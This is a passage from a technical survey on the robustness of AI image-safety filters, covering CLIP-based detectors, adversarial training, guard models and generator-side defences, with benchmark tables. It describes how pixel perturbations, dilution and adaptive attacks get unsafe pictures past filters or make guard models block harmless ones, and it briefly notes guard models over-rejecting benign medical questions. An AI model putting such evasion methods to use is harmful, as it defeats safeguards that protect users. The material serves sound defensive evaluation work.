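How close a perturbed picture's embedding has to stay to the original depends on the filter's margins. A picture with a similarity of 0.25 to a concept is about 3.5 degrees inside a threshold of 0.19, so shifting its embedding directly away from the concept by about 6% of the embedding's length is enough to get it through. FARE reduces the shift on its training pictures but doesn't guarantee a limit on the shift for new ones, so a builder still has to measure how many pictures get through.

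Croce and colleagues examined what the training changes by adjusting the pixels of a grey picture until its embedding matched that of a real photograph. With ordinary CLIP, the result looked like noise, although its embedding had a similarity of 0.99 to the photograph's. With the FARE encoder, the similarity between the same two images was only 0.34. When they repeated the process using the FARE encoder, it produced recognisable versions of the photographs. They also used the method to produce pictures that match a written description. A filter's maintainer could use it to see what a robust encoder associates with a concept, at least for concepts that are harmless to depict.

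### Fine-tuning compared with training from scratch

Wang and colleagues trained ΔCLIP from scratch on perturbed pictures. They used CLIP's usual task of matching pictures to captions, with perturbations that made the pictures match the wrong captions. To save computation, they showed the model 5.12 billion small pictures first, then 512 million at 224 pixels per side and 128 million at 336. Training took about a week on a v4-512 pod, a large cluster of Google's AI chips. By comparison, Croce and colleagues fine-tuned encoders with TeCoA and FARE on two passes through ImageNet, or about 2.6 million pictures.

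The table shows the percentage of all test images that each encoder classified correctly, before and after perturbations of at most 4/255. ObjectNet contains images of household objects in unusual positions, and the last two columns show accuracy at recognising car models.

| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, perturbed | ObjectNet, clean | ObjectNet, perturbed | Cars, clean | Cars, perturbed |
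|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 76.6 | 0 | 71.7 | 0 | 79.4 | 0 |
| TeCoA | 74.9 | 42.5 | 39.6 | 13.1 | 37.8 | 8.5 |
| FARE | 70.8 | 35.4 | 43.9 | 9.7 | 63.8 | 12.7 |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8 | 60.0 | 63.3 | 42.9 | 91.7 | 88.0 |

On ImageNet, about 80% of ΔCLIP's correct answers remain correct when the images are perturbed, compared with about 57% for TeCoA and 50% for FARE. These shares are approximate because the perturbed tests used a random sample of 1,000 images from each dataset.

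The fine-tuned encoders perform much worse outside ImageNet. TeCoA lost less than 2 points of accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures but more than half its accuracy on cars. Wang and colleagues think the encoders overfit because they were fine-tuned on such a narrow dataset. An operator who tested a fine-tuned encoder only on ImageNet would miss most of the lost accuracy.

ΔCLIP also does poorly on some kinds of images. On satellite images, its accuracy was 37.8% before perturbation and 5.0% after, while OpenAI's encoder scored 61.4% on the unperturbed images. On ImageNet-style photographs that are unusually hard for models to classify, ΔCLIP scored 46.1% and OpenAI's encoder scored 77.5%. The training data may explain this second gap, because an ordinary CLIP model trained on LAION's images scored 46.5%.

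Some of ΔCLIP's 17.5-point lead over TeCoA probably comes from differences other than training from scratch. ΔCLIP uses the larger ViT-H/14 architecture and different training data and captions. It also learned to write captions, which the team found helped with both clean and perturbed images. Only a comparison with the same architecture and data would show how much training from scratch contributes.

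Size may matter more in adversarially trained encoders, though the evidence is mixed. According to Zimmerli and colleagues, earlier work found that larger ImageNet classifiers generally resist computed perturbations better. But in the picture-similarity test by Croce and colleagues, a TeCoA version of ViT-L/14 scored 74.9% under attack at 4/255, while the smaller ViT-B/16 scored 79.4%. The two were originally trained on different data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size either.

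Robustness also falls quickly when perturbations exceed the size used in training. In *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested seven CLIP encoders with perturbations of 8/255 on 513 ImageNet pictures that all seven had classified correctly. Ordinary ViT-L/14's accuracy again fell to 0%. The best fine-tuned encoder, a TeCoA model, kept 30.4%, and the other five kept between 3.5% and 24.4%. They did not test ΔCLIP.

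A perturbation budget also doesn't cover other kinds of change. Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary image classifier on pictures with coloured geometric masks. It then handled masks of new shapes, sizes and angles, but not new colours. An encoder trained against faint perturbations may likewise remain vulnerable to the strong colour edits that fooled commercial moderation services.

### Defences applied when the model runs

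Some defences leave the encoder's weights unchanged and alter each picture before classifying it. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, based theirs on the finding that a little random noise moved the embedding of an adversarially perturbed picture much less than that of a clean one. They attribute this to the attacker's search, which leaves the picture at a point where random changes have unusually little effect.

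The defence adds noise to the picture and measures how far the embedding moves, relative to the embedding's length. If it moves by at least 20%, the defence treats the picture as clean and computes nothing further. If it moves less, the defence computes a perturbation that pushes the embedding as far as possible from its current position. This doesn't require the correct label, because the aim is only to move the embedding away from where the attacker put it.

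Against attacks of at most 1/255, the defence raised CLIP's average accuracy under attack across 16 datasets from 2.7% to 39.2%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 61.5% to 59.8%. At 4/255, with more defence steps, accuracy under attack rose from 0.09% to 20.6% and clean accuracy fell to 56.0%. Adding only random noise left accuracy under attack at 0.06%.

The average does not show the large loss of accuracy on some datasets. With the stronger setting, accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures fell from 59.7% to 34.0%, and on photographs of pets from 87.4% to 64.7%. The defence also needs several extra passes through the encoder for each suspect picture, which would add significant computation for a filter that checks every upload.

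All these results assume that the attacker knows the encoder's weights but doesn't know about the defence. An attacker who does know can include it in the search. If T is the step that alters the picture before classification, the evaluator should estimate

$$\max_{|\delta_i|\le\epsilon}L\big(f(T(x+\delta)),\,y\big)$$

instead of searching against f alone and adding T afterwards. Otherwise the test measures how well the defence disrupts perturbations made for a different system. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have got around earlier defences of this kind by adapting to them. They describe how such an attack on their own defence could work but report no results for it, so 20.6% is best read as an upper limit on what it keeps against an informed attacker.

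Adversarial training doesn't depend on the same secrecy, because its robust accuracy is measured by attacking the finished encoder, which is the whole defence. When Xing and colleagues added their own defence to a FARE encoder, average accuracy at 1/255 rose from 20.0% to 33.9%. If an attacker learned to neutralise the added step, the operator would still have the encoder's own robustness.

If this defence misclassifies an unaltered forbidden picture as perturbed, it could also cause a concept filter to let the picture through. Pushing an embedding away from a wrong category can restore the right one in ImageNet classification, but moving it a long way in a concept filter tends to lower every concept score, which may then fall below the threshold. Xing and colleagues didn't test safety filters, so an operator would have to check for this.

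### A direct test on unsafe pictures

Few studies seem to have tested robust CLIP encoders directly on unsafe pictures. Croce and colleagues ran one such test, which they describe as a proof of concept, and wrote that the problem deserves more attention. Their filter stores 500 neutral, 500 pornographic and 500 merely suggestive pictures, and gives each new picture the label of the stored picture with the closest embedding. It uses no concept list or trained head.

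The attacker in this test knew the encoder but not the stored pictures. The attack disguised an unsafe picture by moving its embedding towards those of 16 other neutral pictures, with a budget of 8/255. With an ordinary CLIP encoder, the filter recognised 91.6% of unsafe pictures before the attack and 4.2% after it. With a FARE version of the same encoder, it recognised 92.2% before and 75.0% after. Of the remaining 25%, the filter put 6.4% in the suggestive group, which a service could send to human reviewers.

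LAION's detector has only two labels, so Croce and colleagues removed the suggestive pictures before comparing the filter with it. The table gives the percentage of pictures classified correctly. The last row shows a combined filter that blocks a picture if either detector flags it.

| Filter | Safe, clean | Unsafe, clean | Safe, perturbed | Unsafe, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION's detector | 98.2 | 99.6 | 13.1 | 28.2 |
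| Stored pictures, ordinary CLIP | 95.4 | 99.4 | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| Stored pictures, FARE encoder | 92.2 | 98.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 |
| LAION's detector plus FARE filter | 89.6 | 99.8 | 9.3 | 91.0 |

The FARE encoder greatly improves the filter's results on unsafe pictures but also causes more false alarms. With the same stored pictures, the false positive rate on clean pictures rises from 4.6% with ordinary CLIP to 7.8% with FARE. In the earlier example of a service with 990,000 harmless pictures, the FARE filter would wrongly block about 77,000, compared with about 46,000 for ordinary CLIP, 18,000 for LAION's detector and 103,000 for the combined filter. A larger set of stored pictures would probably reduce the FARE filter's false alarms, since Croce and colleagues kept theirs small to avoid downloading more explicit material.

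The combined filter's 91.0% comes from a test in which the attack on LAION's detector used only its encoder, although its classifier head is public too. When Croce and colleagues attacked the encoder and head together, the detector caught 0% of unsafe pictures, which would leave the combined filter with only the FARE filter's 82.8%. An attacker can also easily turn the combined filter against other users by getting harmless pictures blocked, because fooling either detector is enough. This worked for about 91% of the safe pictures.

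Even the 82.8% may be too high, because the attack was not the strongest possible. In the three-label test, for example, a filter with a TeCoA version of ViT-B/16 caught 32.2% of unaltered unsafe pictures and 36.8% after the attack, so the attacker would have evaded the filter more often by leaving the pictures unaltered. An evaluator should repeat the test with an attack that uses the stored pictures themselves.

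That TeCoA result also shows how poorly ImageNet scores predict a filter's performance. TeCoA resists perturbations better than FARE on ImageNet, but at filtering, the TeCoA version of ViT-B/16 missed two thirds of ordinary unsafe pictures, while the FARE version caught 94.8% of them. Croce and colleagues think training on ImageNet's labels damaged the embeddings of pictures unlike those in ImageNet. FARE avoids much of that damage by keeping its embeddings close to the originals. The comparison did not include ΔCLIP, which has the best ImageNet results.

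The benefit can carry over to systems that use a CLIP encoder as one component. Wang and colleagues also tested the question-answering model LLaVA in their ΔCLIP study. Perturbations of 4/255 cut its accuracy from 71.5% to 0.3% with OpenAI's encoder, but only from 74.8% to 59.6% with ΔCLIP. When they adversarially trained LLaVA with the ordinary encoder still in place, the model stopped working.

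### Problems that pixel robustness leaves in place

Adversarial training trains an encoder to give nearly the same embedding to a picture and a slightly altered copy, but it adds no new information about what the original picture shows. A filter with no concept vector for violence will therefore still pass violent pictures, and a robust encoder may only make it pass them more consistently.

Dilution still works for a similar reason. A picture with a small forbidden detail in a busy scene differs from one that shows the detail alone by far more than 4/255 at most pixels, so it doesn't count as a perturbed copy. If the original encoder gives the busy scene a similarity of 0.15 and the threshold is 0.19, FARE trains the new encoder to reproduce roughly 0.15. The new encoder also copies false associations, such as the one between Donald Trump and "NSFW". ΔCLIP doesn't copy the old embeddings,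 but it still learns to match one vector for the whole picture with one caption, so there is little reason to expect it to prevent dilution.

Fine-tuning could make small details harder to detect. Xing and colleagues found that it made encoders far less sensitive to small pixel changes, including some that carry information. In the LLaVA tests, accuracy on questions about text in clean pictures fell from 37.0% with OpenAI's encoder to 26.2% with FARE and 19.5% with TeCoA, but rose to 42.7% with ΔCLIP. A filter for hateful memes or forged documents depends on reading such text, so its operator should test a fine-tuned encoder on clean examples before replacing the old one.

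## Replacing CLIP with a guard model and combining several checks

An operator who needs more than a similarity score can use a guard model, which checks a picture against a written policy. Guard models cover more kinds of content than most CLIP filters, and they can take the user's request into account. They also cost more to run, and there is only weak evidence that they resist altered pixels better.

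### From a similarity score to a written policy

Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, describe a guard model as a function

$$G(I,T)=(y,c)$$

where I is the picture and T is the text that the user sent with it. The verdict y is safe or unsafe, and c is the category that an unsafe input falls under. The model writes both out as text, for example "unsafe" followed by the code for violent crimes.

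A CLIP image filter does not take T as input. A photograph of a bank card is harmless if the user wants it brighter, but a privacy problem if the user wants the service to read out the number. A guard model can treat the two requests differently, whereas a CLIP filter gives the photograph the same score both times. However, Shi and colleagues cite earlier work in which guard models tended to reject an input whenever the picture alone looked unsafe enough, whatever the text said. Such a model might reject a medical question about an injury.

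Guard models have different categories. Llama Guard 3 Vision, which Meta fine-tuned from an 11-billion-parameter Llama model, has 13, including defamation, elections and specialist advice. Its weapons category is for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and large explosives, so ordinary guns are covered only in connection with crimes. That probably explains why it missed almost every picture in the weapons benchmark mentioned earlier. LlavaGuard has nine categories that suit pictures better, among them nudity, animal cruelty, disasters, and weapons or drugs. Google's ShieldGemma 2 has three standard ones. A builder should compare these definitions with the service's own rules before comparing scores.

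An operator can rewrite the policy in ordinary language, but this helps only if the model follows the new version. Qu and colleagues trained PerspectiveVision, a version of the open model LLaVA fine-tuned on UnsafeBench pictures, to do this. They varied which categories the policy listed and in what order. They also paired unsafe pictures with policies that left out the relevant category, and made "safe" the correct answer. A model that had only memorised which pictures are unsafe would get those examples wrong. But the published test always listed all 11 categories, so it doesn't show whether the model follows a changed policy. An evaluator can check this by running the same pictures with the relevant category in the policy and then without it.

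PerspectiveVision's F1 on the UnsafeBench test pictures was 0.844, slightly below the 0.859 of the linear heads on CLIP. It looked better on five outside collections, but three of those appear to contain only unsafe pictures, so a model that flagged everything would score 1.0 on them. On the other two, PerspectiveVision averaged 0.616, modestly ahead of GPT-4V (0.555) and a much smaller Q16-like CLIP filter with learned text vectors (0.562).

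GPT-4V took 3 seconds and cost about 2 cents to check each picture, while generating a picture with Stable Diffusion 1.4 took only 0.58 seconds in *PromptSafe* (Jing, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Prices have fallen since, but a guard model still has to run a language model for every check.

A guard model's answers can also be hard to process automatically. The general-purpose models in UnsafeBench sometimes wrote long replies or refused, so Qu and colleagues trained a second language model to classify the replies and counted refusals as unsafe. A service needs a fixed answer format and a rule for refusals and timeouts. If it allows images whenever the guard fails to answer, an attacker can get an image through by causing that failure.

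### Whether the pixel tests were strong enough

Many guard models still use a CLIP-type encoder. LLaVA passes image vectors from CLIP to a language model. It uses a vector for each square patch of the image instead of one summary vector, which should help with small details in busy scenes but does not stop an adversarial perturbation from distorting the vectors.

Even so, UnsafeBench reported much higher robust accuracy for vision-language models than for CLIP filters. The first two rows below are for real images. PerspectiveVision's row is for the UnsafeBench test set, which mixes real and generated images.

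| Model | Random noise | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.945 | 0.784 | 0.712 | 0.458 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.995 | 0.621 | 0.472 | 0.163 |
| PerspectiveVision | 0.986 | 0.960 | 0.926 | 0.936 |

LLaVA kept 71.2% of its correct verdicts on real pictures under PGD, compared with at most 0.2% for the CLIP-based filters, but it kept only 45.8% under DeepFool. More than half the pictures therefore had a successful perturbation within the budget, and PGD missed many of them. LAION's detector scored almost the same as LLaVA under DeepFool, 42.3%, but only 0.1% under PGD. A better search for perturbations might lower LLaVA's score as far.

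PGD may have been weak against LLaVA and InstructBLIP because of how the team adapted it. Against a CLIP filter, PGD works directly on the verdict. Against these two models, it instead pushed them towards one particular answer, and the separate language model then decided whether the output meant safe or unsafe. PGD could therefore get closer to its target answer without changing the verdict. Random noise also changed 5.5% of LLaVA's verdicts, compared with 0.1% or less for the CLIP filters, which is odd for a model that is supposed to be more robust.

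The ΔCLIP study also provides direct evidence that LLaVA's encoder is a weak point. Perturbations of 4/255 left LLaVA with almost no correct answers. That budget is about 1.6 times the one in UnsafeBench, so the results don't contradict each other, but together they suggest that LLaVA has little real robustness.

PerspectiveVision's 0.926 is harder to dismiss, because DeepFool did no better than PGD. But Qu and colleagues did not train it on perturbed images, so it is unclear why it would be so much more resistant. Fine-tuning may have made its answers so confident that the gradients no longer guide the attack, as can happen with a classifier head. An evaluator could test this by raising the budget until the attack succeeds and by attacking the encoder alone. Until then, the UnsafeBench comparison shows only that these models withstood a particular set of attacks, not that replacing a CLIP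 filter with a guard model fixes the problem.

### Making a guard model block harmless pictures

In a study presented at a conference in August 2026, Shi and colleagues tested the opposite error by altering harmless everyday pictures so that guard models flagged them as unsafe. They had full access to each model's weights. They took 100 pictures from each of two public collections and paired each picture with ten realistic requests that the attack had not used, such as changing the colour of a car.

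Llama Guard 3 Vision wrongly flagged 78% to 84% of these inputs, depending on the collection and the perturbation budget. Across all four guard models, including LlavaGuard, the range was 70% to 86%. Doubling the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 raised the rates by only 2 to 5 percentage points. The results can't be compared directly with PerspectiveVision's, because even the smaller budget is about three times the one in UnsafeBench and the search was much longer. But they show that fine-tuning a model as a guard doesn't make it robust in general.

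The attack moved a picture's vectors towards those of many unsafe pictures, which is why the user's request made little difference. With no text, Llama Guard 3 Vision still flagged 75% to 78% of the altered pictures. Shi and colleagues also aimed pictures at Llama Guard's categories for violent or sex-related crimes, and the model falsely flagged about 80% of them under the intended category.

An attacker who posts such pictures publicly could make other people's ordinary requests fail and even get their accounts suspended. Suppose 10,000 people upload one to the service in the earlier example, whose filter flags 28,800 of every million pictures. If the filter flags 80% of the copies, reviewers get another 8,000 harmless pictures and the precision of the flags falls from 31% to 24%. The operator may respond by raising the threshold, which lets more forbidden pictures through.

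Ordinary image processing helps only a little. Compressing the altered pictures reduced the attack's success from 78.4% to 71.2%, and the best of three simple treatments, averaging neighbouring pixels, reduced it to 61.4%. Human review works better, because the pictures still look harmless to a person. Once a reviewer has cleared a picture, the service can exempt exact copies of the file. A looser match would also cover resaved copies, but an attacker might be able to make a forbidden picture that matches the cleared one.

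Only 0.7% to 3.7% of the pictures made for one guard model fooled another, which Shi and colleagues attribute to the models' different image encoders. A service could therefore require a second guard with a different encoder to agree before it penalises a user. But an attacker who knows both models can search for a picture that fools both. Some attacks also transfer much better. In the earlier test on two commercial detectors, all 100 pictures that researchers had altered using only public CLIP models got past both.

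### How much a second filter adds

If a service blocks a picture whenever either of two filters flags it, a forbidden picture gets through only if both miss it. Let m₁ be the share that the first filter misses, and m₂|₁ the share of those misses that the second filter also misses. The share that gets past both is

$$m=m_1\times m_{2|1}$$

Take two filters that each miss 10% of unsafe pictures. Everything depends on how often they miss the same ones:

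| Share of the first filter's misses that the second also misses | Missed by both | Misses per 10,000 unsafe pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent errors) | 1% | 100 |
| 60% | 6% | 600 |
| 100% (same pictures) | 10% | 1,000 |

An evaluator can't tell these cases apart from each filter's accuracy alone, and has to run the second filter on the pictures the first one missed. That takes a large test set, because 500 unsafe pictures yield only about 50 misses. If the second filter misses 30 of those, its true miss rate on such pictures could be anywhere from 46% to 72%.

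In a comparison of judges by Kharlapenko and colleagues, LAION's detector missed 89% of the nudity violations that had got past DALL·E 3's own safeguards. If a first layer misses 10% of unsafe pictures, adding a backup with that miss rate lowers the share missed only to 8.9%.

A second filter also adds false alarms. If each filter wrongly flags 2% of harmless pictures and these errors are independent, the pair wrongly blocks 3.96%. In the example with 990,000 harmless pictures, that is about 19,400 more false alarms than with one filter. The second filter catches 900 more unsafe pictures if the misses are independent, but only 400 at the 60% overlap. Each extra catch therefore comes with about 22 more false alarms if the misses are independent and about 49 at the 60% overlap.

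Filters that share an encoder are more likely to miss the same images, because a distorted embedding affects every filter that uses it. A LLaVA-based guard used alongside the Stable Diffusion checker may have this problem. An evaluator should measure how often the filters miss the same images, with separate results for ordinary images, images from reworded prompts, and images with altered pixels, because filters whose errors look independent on ordinary images may fail together under attack.

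Some combinations of checks widen the range of content covered more than they provide a second check on the same content. Q16 and NudeNet are commonly paired, for example, but only one of them is designed to catch violations in any given category. Qu and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.665 for the pair across the categories the two cover.

An operator can reduce cost and false alarms by running a CLIP filter on everything and sending only the flagged pictures to a guard model, but this can only lower recall. At the low threshold in the earlier example, the CLIP filter flags 59,000 of a million pictures, including 9,500 of the 10,000 unsafe ones. Checking only those 59,000 at GPT-4V's price would cost $1,180 instead of $20,000, and the guard should clear most of the 49,500 harmless ones. But the guard never receives the 500 unsafe pictures that the CLIP filter passed. If it also misses 10%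 of the unsafe pictures it receives, the service blocks 8,550 unsafe pictures, compared with 9,000 for a guard that checks everything and misses 10%.

### Checking or changing the prompt

A prompt check complements an image filter because it uses different information. Latent Guard, described earlier, needs little extra computation because it uses the text encoder that the generator already runs. During training, Liu and colleagues moved each concept's vector closer to prompts containing the concept and further from other prompts, including the harmless version of the same sentence.

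Any filter that answers only yes or no helps a persistent user find its limits. *Disciplined Diffusion* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes returning an edited picture instead of a refusal. The system compares the prompt with whole groups of harmful and harmless examples, finds the part of the picture that best matches the harmful group, and alters only that part. Users therefore don't get a blank result after a false alarm. Attackers still get some feedback, because they can see that the requested content is missing and try again. An honest user may not realise that a filter caused the change.

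Other methods keep the prompt's wording and steer the generator by adding a learned vector to the prompt's embedding. Jing and colleagues trained such vectors on 572 pairs of unsafe prompts and harmless rewrites. A small classifier on CLIP's text encoder estimates how risky each prompt is, and its score sets the strength of the added vector, so ordinary prompts stay almost unchanged. This classifier is itself a CLIP filter, and a reworded prompt that gets a low risk score from it also gets little protection.

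The table gives the percentage of pictures that the study's image checker classified as unsafe. The average also includes violent and disturbing content.

| Method | Sexual | Political | Average of four categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, unchanged | 72.6 | 32.8 | 38.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, retrained on filtered pictures | 48.8 | 36.3 | 34.3 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strongest setting | 44.8 | 25.9 | 22.0 |
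| SafeGen | 2.5 | 32.3 | 13.4 |
| SafeGuider | 11.4 | 8.5 | 8.3 |
| PromptSafe | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.4 |

Removing explicit pictures from the training data, as the developers of Stable Diffusion 2.1 did, lowered the share of sexual content by a third but did not reduce political content. SafeGen changes the generator so that sexual content comes out blurred, but it does not affect political pictures either. Filters have the same coverage gaps. PromptSafe's 2.4% is probably too optimistic because Jing and colleagues used the same checker to select their training prompts, so its blind spots would affect both the training and the score.

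### Encoders trained to avoid unsafe content

CLIP's text encoder also guides many image generators, so some researchers retrain the encoder. Safe-CLIP does this with paired safe and unsafe pictures and captions, moving each unsafe item towards its safe partner. Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues (2025), in *SafeR-CLIP*, found that the partners often match badly. In one case, the safe partner for a caption about a gun on a table next to a child described a cake and some fruit. Pulling such pairs together distorts the embedding space.

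SafeR-CLIP looks for the closest harmless caption instead. If v is the new embedding of an unsafe picture, t<sub>u</sub> the original embedding of its accurate caption and t<sub>s</sub> that of the closest harmless caption, one part of the training reduces

$$\log\left(1+e^{\cos(v,t_u)-\cos(v,t_s)}\right)$$

This gets smaller as the picture moves away from its true description and towards the harmless one. When Yousaf and colleagues put SafeR-CLIP's retrained text encoder into Stable Diffusion 1.4, the average unsafe score over a set of risky prompts fell from 37.1 to 16.0, about the same as with Safe-CLIP. SafeR-CLIP did less damage to CLIP's accuracy at classifying pictures from written descriptions, though the loss was still large. Averaged over 11 collections, accuracy fell from 74.3% to 60.2% with SafeR-CLIP and to 52.2% with Safe-CLIP.

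Such an encoder is unsuitable for a safety checker, which relies on explicit pictures lying close to explicit concepts. This training deliberately removes that closeness. With ordinary CLIP, 94.1% of the texts retrieved for a set of explicit photographs were unsafe, compared with 10.7% for SafeR-CLIP. A concept filter on the new encoder would probably pass most of those photographs. The encoder is also unsuitable for guard models. When Yousaf and colleagues put it into LLaVA, the share of explicit photographs with captions classified as unsafe fell from 75.5% to 25.4%. That drop is welcome in a captioning tool, but a guard model has to recognise explicit content.

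*Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models* (Ahn and Jung) goes further by mapping unsafe prompts to the safe embeddings least like them. It also makes the embedding of "nudity" match that of an empty prompt, so an attacker can't extract the concept and add it back. Training takes 90 seconds, and images from harmless prompts keep their quality. The attack success rate on Stable Diffusion 1.5 was 0.52%, averaged over several collections of unsafe and adversarial prompts. On the newer FLUX.1, which has more than one text encoder, it was 9.47%, compared with about 40% for the best earlier method.

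The results for these attacks rely on NudeNet, which missed 92% of the violations in the harder DALL·E 3 sample, so the true rates may be higher. The reduction is too large for missed detections to explain all of it. On one set of risky prompts, NudeNet's count of exposed breasts, genitals and buttocks fell from 369 to 1, compared with 154 for Safe-CLIP in the same test.

### Steering the generator while it works

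A diffusion generator starts with random noise and removes a little predicted noise at each step, so a safety system can also act before the picture is finished. Han and Lee (2026), in *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small network to estimate from the half-made picture whether the result will be unsafe. A second network then decides how strongly to intervene:

$$\tilde{\epsilon}_t=\epsilon_t-\kappa\,a_t\,d_t$$

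Here ε<sub>t</sub> is the noise the generator predicts at step t, and d<sub>t</sub> is the part of that prediction that points towards unsafe content. The second network sets a<sub>t</sub> between 0 (no correction) and 1 (full-strength correction), and κ is a fixed scale.

On three versions of Stable Diffusion, 41% to 52% of the pictures from risky prompts were unsafe without protection. With earlier methods, 20% to 31% were still unsafe, and with Han and Lee's method, 17% to 23% were. The earlier method UCE left 23% to 30% of pictures unsafe in these tests but only 11% in the PromptSafe study, so the choice of prompts and judge matters as much as some of the differences between methods. An operator who uses any of these systems still needs to check the finished picture, since roughly one risky prompt in five produces an unsafe one.

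Han and Lee also tested an attacker who changes the prompt and the partly generated image during generation. Under this attack, earlier defences left 51% to 69% of the images unsafe, and theirs left 28% to 48%. Users of a hosted service normally can't access those intermediate steps. Someone running the generator at home can, but they can also switch off the controller.

### When no filter runs

The same objection applies to every separate check in an open generator, including the Stable Diffusion checker. Changes to the generator's weights are harder to undo, but people can restore the original text encoder or fine-tune the model again. Yousaf and colleagues made the unsafe pictures for their benchmark with a version of Stable Diffusion that someone else had tuned for such content and shared on Hugging Face.

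In *Unmoderated by Design*, a report for the research organisation AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) measured how often checks are missing from Hugging Face's Spaces, which let anyone run a model in a browser. In June 2026 they collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 tasks, then had a language model read the source code of those that produce pictures or video. Only 3% of these showed evidence of checking their output, usually with the Stable Diffusion checker, and none checked prompts or uploaded pictures. The language model may have misread some of the code, but with a figure this low, a few mistakes would not change the overall result much.

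They also tested the nine models behind the most prominent image-editing Spaces, using an AI-generated picture of a person and one plain request to undress the person. Seven complied. The request used no rewording or altered pixels, so this was not technically evasion. Nothing checked the result, so a better encoder would have made no difference.

Bouchaud and Semenzin ran their own image-editing Spaces for a week to see what people ask for. The Spaces recorded requests and returned an error message instead of a picture. Of 1,081 different requests, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those sought to undress or sexualise a person in the uploaded picture. Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because they had not advertised the Spaces for sexual use. That claim is too strong, because the data cover only one week on a few Spaces, and people who kept getting errors may have reworded their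 requests and been counted several times.

If 61% of requests seek to undress or sexualise someone, as in this sample, and each would produce a forbidden picture, then 99% of the pictures blocked by a filter with 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate would be forbidden. At a base rate of 1%, the figure for the same filter was only 31%. Even a share much lower than 61% would weaken the usual argument that filters block too many harmless pictures.

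Individual developers have little reason to add a check, so the platform is in a better position to act. Hugging Face's rules already forbid sexual content made without consent. The web page for AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) describes a prototype from August that automatically tests whether an app can produce such pictures, and it found Spaces that could. The law may add pressure too. In June 2026 the European Parliament approved a ban on AI systems that are designed to make non-consensual intimate pictures or that lack reasonable safeguards against them. The ban was due to take effect on 2 December 2026, but the Council of the EU still had to adopt it when the report came out.
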